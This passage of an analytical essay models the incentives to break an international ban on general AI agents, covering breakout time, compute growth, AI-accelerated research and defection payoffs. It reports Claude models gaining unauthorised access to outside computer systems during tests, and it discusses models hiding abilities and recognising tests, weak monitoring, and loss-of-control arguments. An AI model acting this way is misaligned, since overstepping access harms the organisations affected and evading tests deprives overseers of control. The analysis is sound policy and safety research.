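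Nuclear deterrence protects a country from conquest better than it protects its share of the world economy. A government could credibly threaten nuclear war if invaded, but it could hardly do so because a rival's economy was growing at 15% a year. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to military dominance, since this also depends on deterrence and political choices. A defector facing a nuclear-armed rival might therefore gain wealth and bargaining power without being able to dictate terms. Against a neighbour with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, a much smaller lead could be enough to win a war.

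## How permitted progress makes crossing faster and cheaper

The temptation to break a ban can grow even if a general agent never becomes more valuable, because better permitted technology makes the agent easier to build. Breakout time matters most here, since the defector has to finish before others find out and stop it. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of catching a secret project and shutting it down. A project that takes T months then has this chance of success:

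s = 0.95^T

The table puts this into the payoff formula and keeps the other values from the first invented example (r = 0.1, L = 200, P = 40, K = 10). The last column gives the value gap at which defection breaks even.

| Breakout time | Chance of success | Payoff if the value gap is 100 | Value gap needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | −33 | 330 |
| 24 months | 29% | −18 | 168 |
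| 12 months | 54% | 9 | 81 |
| 6 months | 74% | 31 | 53 |

With the gap fixed at 100, defection becomes worthwhile once breakout time falls below about 15 months. Breakout time is shrinking because the number of chips is growing, algorithms are becoming more efficient, AI tools are speeding up AI research, and general models need little work to become agents.

### More chips and better algorithms

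The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI, the research group that published that estimate, has more recently reported that the computing power new chips add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even at the slower rate, the total would still more than double every year.

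Raw computing power also understates how much work agents can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over one year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. A treaty that counted only chips and arithmetic operations would miss much of the increase in capacity.

The number of lawful chips a government could seize varies widely between countries. About 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An American government could therefore seize about seven times as much as a Chinese one. Epoch AI points out that much of this computing power is outside the leading AI companies, so inspectors who watched only those companies would miss a large part of what a defector could use.

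Better algorithms help a defector that can't get more chips. Suppose a secret project has so few chips that training a general agent would take ten years. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training. At that rate, if the project waits two years while other people publish better methods, the training takes 13 months. The project finishes in about three years instead of ten, and for the first two it does nothing an inspector could detect.

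Running the finished system also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. That range is too wide for planning, but even at the low end, a million-dollar job would cost about $1,400 after three years.

### AI that helps to build AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI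 and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and METR's benchmark estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the assessment.

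Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to supply half the progress and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for good ideas getting harder to find, and very tentatively puts the speed-up at about tenfold.

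Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. This is weak support, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. When researchers work faster, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the power it uses to train the final model. Counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

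software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Anthropic would need 5.3 times as much labour to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast if its research compute had stayed on its old trend, but only 2.2 times as much if research compute had risen to three times that trend. The lower figure fits better with Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. If coding used to take half of a researcher's effort, eight times as much code would make the researcher about 2.8 times as productive, and Anthropic thinks the code figures overstate the gain.

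This disagreement matters for a ban because a secret project can copy AI tools much more easily than it can hide chips. In Tadepalli's model, a project with the same labour and tools as a leading company but a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about an eighth of the pace. To match the company's pace, it would need 43 times as much labour. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict research compute.

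A ban on general agents might hardly slow AI-assisted research. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, so people have still been directing that work as AI speeds it up. A no-actions rule would stop researchers from letting AI run experiments, but Aguirre's rule might allow systems that only do coding.

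Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Such a wait gives a company time to test each model before relying on it. It would do less to lengthen breakout time, because a defector could use the newest available model at once.

### From a general model to an agent

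A defector may not need to train a model, because developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, run and modify. In an Epoch AI test described by Bogaart and colleagues, one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

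This was one kind of task, so it doesn't show that GLM 5.3 could pursue open-ended goals in most fields. But the model already had the skill, and its users mainly had to let it run programs and see the results. If a ban allowed a much more capable general model to give advice, turning that model into an agent might take just as little work.

The table compares how two kinds of ban would affect the four trends.

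| What shortens breakout time | Latest estimate | Ban on agents alone | Ban that also covers research and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | Total up about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 | Continues | Stops, if inspectors control production |
| Better algorithms | Computation needed falls about threefold a year | Continues | Slows, but secret research and leaks remain |
| AI-assisted research | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before | Mostly continues if AI may run experiments | Slows, but existing models can still help a secret project |
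| Turning a model into an agent | About $1,000 per autonomous attack on Firefox | Stays cheap while general models are lawful | Stays cheap for models that already exist |

### Setting the line by breakout time

One response is to base the ban on breakout time. A September 2026 proposal does this by borrowing from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. The proposal would allow a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. It counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological weapons attack.

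The limit on permitted AI would have to be set well short of dangerous AI because the last part of the path is likely to be the quickest. Each new model helps researchers build the next, so going from 80% to 100% of the way should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. Suppose the last stage takes six months and the one before it takes a year. Moving the limit back from 80% to 60% would then triple breakout time, from six months to 18. By contrast, owning 25 pounds of enriched uranium does not make it easier to enrich the next 25.

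The target of two to three years includes a large margin for error. If inspectors aim for three years and the true figure is one, governments still have some time to react. But if inspectors aim for one year and the true figure is four months, a defector might finish before the relevant officials have met.

Regulators could reach the same breakout time by allowing better models and fewer chips, or worse models and more chips. They would also have to adjust the limits as circumstances changed, because breakout time keeps shrinking under any fixed limit. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, regulators could order companies to delete their most capable permitted model, or could lower the number of chips each company may hold.

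The proposal would take away tools people already use. It would delete at least GPT-6 and the 5.1 versions of Claude Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Many people who rely on these models would probably resist. A company or intelligence service could also keep a secret copy, which would put it well ahead of everyone who complied.

Deleting models also widens the value gap, because a general agent is worth more when the lawful alternatives are worse. In the table at the start of this section, lengthening breakout time from one year to three raises the break-even gap from 81 to 330. A ban that barely deters defection at one year would therefore be stronger at three, unless deleting the models more than quadrupled the value gap.

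Deletion alone might not delay self-improving AI long enough. According to the proposal, self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, and the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. Even if companies deleted every closed model more advanced than the best open-weight ones, self-improving AI would be only 18 to 32 months away at the leading companies' pace. A secret project with few chips would be slower, so the two-year minimum depends heavily on controlling chips.

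### Whether held-back progress arrives in a jump

A ban may let unused capacity, usually called an overhang, build up. If chips keep improving while nobody is allowed to train a general agent on them, the progress the ban held back could arrive in a jump once the ban ends or somebody breaks it. Opponents of pausing AI often argue that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, because society would have less time to adapt.

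A search through several hundred graphs of technological progress, including 135 entries in a database of costs and production, found only one close precedent. The land speed record stalled in 1939, when war turned industry to other work, and rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, military demand produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. The record then rose very fast for two years but stalled again just short of its earlier trend.

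Other apparent cases had different causes. Optical cables improved suddenly after a pause, but the pause happened because the next generation needed three design changes to work together. American alcohol producers might have benefited from 13 years of improvements in industrial methods when Prohibition ended in 1933. Price data are lacking, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

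Overhangs are rare for several plausible reasons. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with strict rules. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields and may not come back. Suppliers also have less reason to improve an input, such as a chip, after a ban removes one of its main uses.

These reasons apply less well to a ban on agents alone, because lawful AI would keep investors, engineers and chip makers in business. The land speed record is therefore a better comparison than the many technologies that never caught up, since air forces kept paying for better jet engines while nobody was building faster cars. A defector could also use the accumulated chips and methods straight away, without waiting for the ban to end or for investors to regain their enthusiasm.

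A ban that also covered chips and research would prevent most of the build-up. Chip production is unusually easy to control because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it produces only about 60 a year. Halting production would stop the overhang from growing, but the overhang would take years to shrink because existing chips would remain. At growth of 3.3-fold a year, about 91% of the world's AI computing power is less than two years old, and AI chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

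### Why an indefinite ban needs stronger enforcement

A ban with no end date has to become stricter as the forbidden system gets cheaper to build. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international restriction made chips ten times as expensive, hardware progress at that rate would cancel the increase within seven to ten years. In computer vision, better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If general AI followed both trends, they would cancel the tenfold increase in just under two years.

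Based on one estimate of the human brain's computing power, it may one day be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's main limit. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. At that price, inspectors would have to look for small groups with modest budgets as well as large data centres. They would also have to suppress new ideas, because much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published papers.

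Critics of an indefinite pause conclude that maintaining one for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. They compare AI to tax havens, which have survived repeated international efforts to eliminate them because each haven gains by refusing to cooperate. A country that defied a pause on AI could gain far more.

The argument assumes that costs would keep falling during a ban as they did before it. Those earlier declines came from industries with large markets and researchers who were free to publish. A ban that closed the most advanced chip factories and stopped most training research would slow the decline, so enforcement would need to be strict from the start but could tighten more gradually. A ban on agents alone would let costs keep falling, because customers of lawful AI would still be paying for progress in chips and training. It would require much less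 surveillance at first, but might eventually require more than the broader ban.

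## Whether the defector would get the benefit at all

A defector that evades every inspector and finishes its general agent in time could still gain nothing, because it might lose control of the agent. The payoff formula represents this risk with r, the chance of losing control, and L, what the defector would then lose. In the first invented example, with a value gap of 100 and an even chance of success, defection is worthwhile only if r is below about 13%. If better tools raise the chance of success to 80% and halve the cost of the attempt while the gap stays the same, the limit rises to 28%. Some authors believe the risk is far above either figure, in which case breaking the ban would be foolish however good the permitted tools became.

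### Two arguments that the prize is a trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. They accept those people's assumptions and argue that the same assumptions make a race far too dangerous:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
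2. States understand this and care above all about their own survival.
3. A rival that sees such a project nearing completion therefore has reason to attack it, sabotage it or steal the results.
4. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control.
5. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
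6. Whoever did control the system could overpower their own country's government and courts.
7. So states do better if nobody builds superintelligence than if they race, and a state has reason to build it only if it expects others to.

The argument depends most on premise 1, because every danger on the list comes from how powerful the system would be. If a general agent only made its owner richer, rivals would have little reason to start a war over it, and the owner could probably survive losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

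But a decisive advantage also increases the gain from defecting. Leaving aside penalties and costs, defection is worthwhile when r is below G/(G + L), which is one-third if G is 100 and L is 200. If both become ten times as large, the limit is still one-third. The argument therefore also depends on premise 2. A state that only wants to survive gains little from dominating others, but a ruler who wants dominance may think the risk worth taking. For a faction that wants power at home, what premise 6 describes is a reason to defect.

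Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), goes further and argues that nobody could control a superintelligence built by anything like today's methods:

1. Meaningful control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down.
2. Controlling a superintelligence would mean a contest with a faster, more strategic and more capable opponent, which people would lose.
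3. Even if the system shared its owner's aims, it would think too quickly and in too complex a way for the owner to direct it.
4. Competition, the pressure to delegate and the ability of AI systems to spread by themselves would weaken any controls that might have worked.
5. AI at about the human level could improve itself into superintelligence before anyone had learned to control it.
6. So the first builder would hold the new power briefly, if at all.

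To illustrate premise 3, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so a year of the company's work would feel like about a week.

But an owner might still benefit from a system it could not direct. Shareholders who cannot understand their managers' decisions still collect dividends if the managers share their aims. The claim that a defector would get nothing therefore depends mainly on premise 2, that the system's goals conflict with its owner's. For a ban on general agents, the claim also needs premise 5, because otherwise a defector could build an agent it could still control and stop there.

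People often defend the idea of such a conflict by arguing that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent would seek it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much the formal results behind this idea prove. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether people would lose power even if AI systems acquired a great deal of it. For example, an agent might accumulate its own money while still serving its owner fairly well, which a defector could regard as tolerable.

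Aguirre also accepts that a controllable superintelligence may be possible in theory, if developers mathematically verified their systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. A secret project hurrying to finish before inspectors arrived would probably not take such a slow route.

### Why a state might build it anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that two rational rivals may rush ahead even when both expect to lose by it. In Tan's model, each can deploy a general AI. V is the value of the prize, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each side and I is the cost of deploying. If r is again the chance of losing control and the winner takes the whole prize, the side that deploys first can expect:

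(1 − r)V − rD − I

The side that waits can expect:

−rD

A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, so the damage, D, cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/(1 − r), however large D is. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds (I + rD)/(1 − r). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

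Suppose r is one half, I is 10 and D is 200. Going first beats going second if the prize is worth more than 20, but it has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 220. With a prize of 100, the side that goes first expects to lose 60, while the side that waits expects to lose 100. If D rises to 2,000, the second threshold rises to 2,020 but the first stays at 20. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region, where going first has an expected loss but waiting has a larger one, without making either side more cautious.

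The result depends on the rival deploying if the player doesn't, so that waiting gives no protection. A ban is meant to change exactly that. Let q be the player's estimate of the chance that somebody else will deploy anyway, at the same risk. Going first is then better when:

(1 − r)V − I > (1 − q)rD

With a prize of 100 and D at 200, the player deploys if q is above 60%. Raising D to 2,000 raises that threshold to 96%. A larger catastrophe therefore deters defection, as long as the parties mostly trust each other to keep to the ban. Tan makes a related point about a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that cooperation can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The players in that study choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing.

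A government may also regard defeat by a rival as almost as bad as a catastrophe, which makes it more willing to take the risk. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers defeat and catastrophe equally bad, it builds. Assuming that a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and ignoring any gain from winning, the United States would build if it thought defeat was at least 44% as bad as catastrophe.

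Katzke and Futerman nevertheless expect imperfect verification to be enough, because each side wants to cooperate if the other does. Their numerical example appears to swap two payoffs. With those corrected, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if they race, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim gets 0. A state should then keep to the agreement if it thinks the other side is at least 11% likely to do so. If a lone defector got 9, the threshold would be 50%. Anything that makes lone defection more rewarding therefore raises the standard inspectors have to meet.

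Tan is less optimistic about verification once general AI is close. As long as inspections show that a rival is years away, each side has time to be careful. But if they show that a rival is nearly ready, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Accurate inspections could set off the race they were supposed to prevent. This is a serious problem for a ban under which permitted tools keep improving, because shorter breakout times bring every side closer to general AI.

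Tan's remedy is to promise the loser part of the prize. If the loser gets a share c, going first is better only when V exceeds I/[(1 − 2c)(1 − r)]. A share of one-quarter doubles the threshold in the example from 20 to 40, and an equal split removes any reason to go first. The loser would have to get about 48% for deployment to wait until it benefits the two sides combined. But a government that had just broken a treaty might struggle to convince anyone that it would keep this promise.

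### Why the most optimistic actor matters

Since a defector acts on its own estimate of the risk, a ban could fail even if Aguirre were completely right about superintelligence.

The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly underestimates the risk. Suppose the true value of r is 30%, and each actor's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With ten actors, the lowest estimate is about 15% on average. With 20, it is about 11%, which is low enough to make defection attractive in the first invented example, even though the average actor would not find it attractive. Cheaper chips and better algorithms can therefore endanger a ban just by increasing the number of actors able to break it.

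This calculation exaggerates the effect if everyone relies on the same evidence, because their errors will be similar. A permitted tool that forecast the risk accurately, as LawZero hopes its Predictor could, might bring the estimates closer together. But the most optimistic actor would have to believe the forecast, and it might be the most optimistic because it ignored such advice.

An actor may also think its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan shows that this belief adds D times the perceived difference in risk to the value of going first. In the earlier example, suppose a player thinks its own system has a 40% chance of escaping control and its rival's has a 50% chance. With D at 200, the difference adds 20, twice the cost of deploying, so the player would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Its incentive to go first grows with how bad it thinks a catastrophe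 would be.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares of MIRI, describes AI company leaders who already reason this way. They acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but say they cannot stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors, which cannot be true of all of them. A ban would not remove this motive, because a government that expected others to cheat could justify cheating in the same way.

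### What better tools do to the estimate

Safety research during a ban could lower the real risk of building a general agent but also make defection more attractive. In Tan's model, cutting this risk (r) from 50% to 10% lowers the minimum prize that would justify going first from 20 to about 11.

Research can make breaking the ban less dangerous but also more likely, so whether the world becomes safer depends on which effect is larger. Suppose research cuts r, the chance that a breach causes catastrophe, from 30% to 10%. If the chance that somebody breaks the ban rises from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 1.5% to 1%. If the chance of a breach rises to 40% instead, the chance of catastrophe rises to 4%. The most dangerous time may come when general agents are safe enough to tempt a government to break the ban but not yet safe enough to justify lifting it.

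New evidence of misbehaviour can have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

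OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after these and other incidents, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Several researchers and company leaders also came to favour slower development, partly because of the incidents and partly because AI was improving so quickly.

Tan doubts that such warnings would slow a race, because they raise estimates of D, which cancels out. But people would mostly learn about r from an incident like these, and r does not cancel out completely. In Tan's model, raising r from 50% to 75% doubles the prize needed to justify going first, from 20 to 40. An actor that blamed the incident on a rival's carelessness might still become more eager to go first.

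A ban could also reduce the number of warning signs. A model that only answers questions cannot break into a computer system, so a ban on all actions would leave researchers with few chances to see AI misbehave. They could still publish new safety methods, and after ten years with few incidents, a government might conclude that general agents had become safe even though nobody had really tested one. Aguirre's rule would provide somewhat more evidence, since narrow systems could still act.

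Even with plenty of access to working agents, experts find the risk hard to estimate. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on a long chain of judgements, including that hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic also warns that its models may have better hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

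In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the low risk rating was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a deeper investigation might have reached a firmer conclusion.

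This should not reassure a defector much, because the current models seemed safe due to their limited abilities, and a general agent would not have those limits. Cotra adds that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the tests. Two governments could therefore study the same evidence and reach different estimates of r, such as 2% and 40%. In the first invented example, the more optimistic government would expect a payoff of 17 from defecting, and the other would expect −40. If the optimistic government kept its project secret, it could not ask outside experts to check its estimate first.

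## How the gap turns into a temptation to defect

A government tempted to break a ban has to guess how dangerous a general agent would be and how its rivals will respond. If they discover the project early and restart their own, it ends up in a race instead of gaining an advantage over them. Gan's model of an AI pause assigns a value to each outcome and calculates how much monitoring would make cheating not worth the risk.

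The model tests an agreement like the one in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The pause in the model lasts 36 months and involves two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind.

### Four outcomes

Each of two countries either pauses or secretly continues development. Gan assigns a payoff of 1 to a country's survival and another 4 to sole control of advanced AI. If only one country continues development, it gains sole control; otherwise, the two share control equally. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 40% if both do.

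| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other never answers (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if they both paused.

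Monitoring can change this. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country's payoff is 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country does better by racing than by waiting.

A cheat therefore gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if it does not. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The model expresses this as a measure of temptation:

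ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Suppose inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month. Their chance of doing so within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least ξ/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 per month. With ξ = 0.383, the critical window is 0.383 × 27/1.5, or about 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

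This is weak security. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would take an average of 31 months to detect a breakout, and a country that tried one anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding before it was detected. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to buy. The agreement holds because cheating is not quite worth the risk, so a government that wanted control more than the model assumes would have good odds of success if it cheated.

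### How the agreement runs out of time

At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress by picking up methods from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, however, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, slightly faster than the recent worldwide trend. A later breakout therefore takes less time to succeed, even if both countries have kept to the agreement until then and the gap between them has stayed the same. The table assumes that the leader can restart as soon as inspectors raise the alarm.

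| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes the critical window of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race and get a payoff of 1.0 than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement lasts only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two.

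The cost of monitoring matters even more. If it were halved, cooperation would last until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. Cooperation would never begin if the cost doubled. Nobody knows the true cost, because much of the equipment does not exist. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's plan needs declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. By the project's assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

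Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. In the model, the countries make one round of decisions and cannot renegotiate, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. Repeated rounds could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheated would lose future benefits, but false alarms could make cooperation harder.

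Another assumption of the model is that a follower wins once it overtakes the leader's frozen position. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. A breakout is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack or to extract concessions.

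### Rivals of equal strength

Two equally capable countries have no gap to close, so either would be ahead as soon as it cheated. What matters then is how long it needs to build a decisive lead. Let Δ be the size of that lead, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause, and let d be the number of months since the pause began. The response window is:

window = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

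Research capacity doubles every 12 months in the model, so its growth rate γ is (ln 2)/12 per month. If a 12-month lead is decisive, e^(γΔ) is 2. Twelve months into the pause, e^(−γd) is one half, and the window is (12/ln 2) × ln 1.5, or 7.02 months. That is barely above the critical window, and cooperation ends at month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation never starts.

A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is a problem for a ban that rewards members with chips, because the chips make rivals' computing power more equal. If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and an agreement with such a follower could at least begin.

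Unequal stakes also weaken the agreement. If the follower expects only 45% of the control after either a race or a pause, it has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from a breakout, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. If the follower expects 55%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7.

### Adding tools that improve

In Gan's model, both countries stop capability research and any AI adoption that would increase their capabilities. The four payoffs are fixed, and only computing power and safety knowledge grow, so the model cannot show what happens when lawful tools improve during a ban.

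Its formulas can show this if we change the payoffs. Only the first row below is Gan's calculation. The other rows change the payoffs by invented amounts and keep the same monitoring cost and fall in catch-up time.

| Effect of better tools | C | T | R | Critical window | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Every country gains 0.5 in every outcome | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
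| Countries gain 0.5 only while they comply | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 months | Month 31.8 or later |
| Cheats keep the 0.5 unless inspectors catch them | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 4.1 months | Month 31.8 or later |
| A breakout becomes worth 0.8 more | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 12.5 months | Never starts |
| A lone defector's risk falls from 20% to 12% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 9.9 months | About month 7 |
| All three catastrophe risks fall by 40% | 2.62 | 3.6 | 1.48 | 14.7 months | Never starts |

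If tools add the same amount to every payoff, the temptation to defect does not change, because it depends only on differences between payoffs. If only compliant countries benefit, the critical window shrinks from 6.9 months to 1.3. A benefit of 0.7 would remove the temptation, because even an undetected breakout would then yield no more than cooperation.

The temptation to defect depends less on how good the permitted tools are than on whether a defector would keep their benefits. If it would, a government could spend years improving its lawful medical and industrial AI without making the ban any safer.

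The temptation to defect grows when tools raise the payoff from breaking out alone. This could happen if a country built many data centres and robots for lawful use and an agent could take them over. If the payoff rises from 3.2 to 4.0, the agreement cannot start, because the critical window then exceeds the 12 months available on the first day. If it instead rises slowly, by 0.02 a month, cooperation ends shortly before month 12 rather than at month 18.9.

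Safety research can have either effect. Gan considers a promise by both countries to do equal amounts of it, binding only while both comply. The simulated risk of catastrophe during a pause falls by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6, shortens the critical window to 5.44 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

If the research also cuts a lone defector's risk by about a third, as published methods probably would, the critical window rises to 7.7 months, which is longer than with no extra research. If it protects a lone defector without making the pause safer, the window is 9.9 months, as in the table. If it makes every outcome safer by the same proportion, the agreement never starts, because countries have less reason to avoid a safer race.

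### When there is more to lose

Adding 0.5 to every outcome assumes that people still enjoy the tools after a catastrophe. More realistically, a catastrophe would destroy those benefits too. Suppose instead that tools double the value of survival from 1 to 2. Cooperation offers the best chance of survival, so its payoff rises most. The critical window falls to 4.3 months, and the agreement lasts until about month 31.

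If further improvement raises the value of survival above 3, a country whose rival breaks out would rather wait than restart, because a race would put too much at risk. The rival can then cheat without fearing a response. Breaking out remains more attractive than cooperating until the value of survival reaches 8, after which neither country wants to take the extra risk. Between 3 and 8, the threat of a race doesn't deter either country, so the agreement needs some other punishment.

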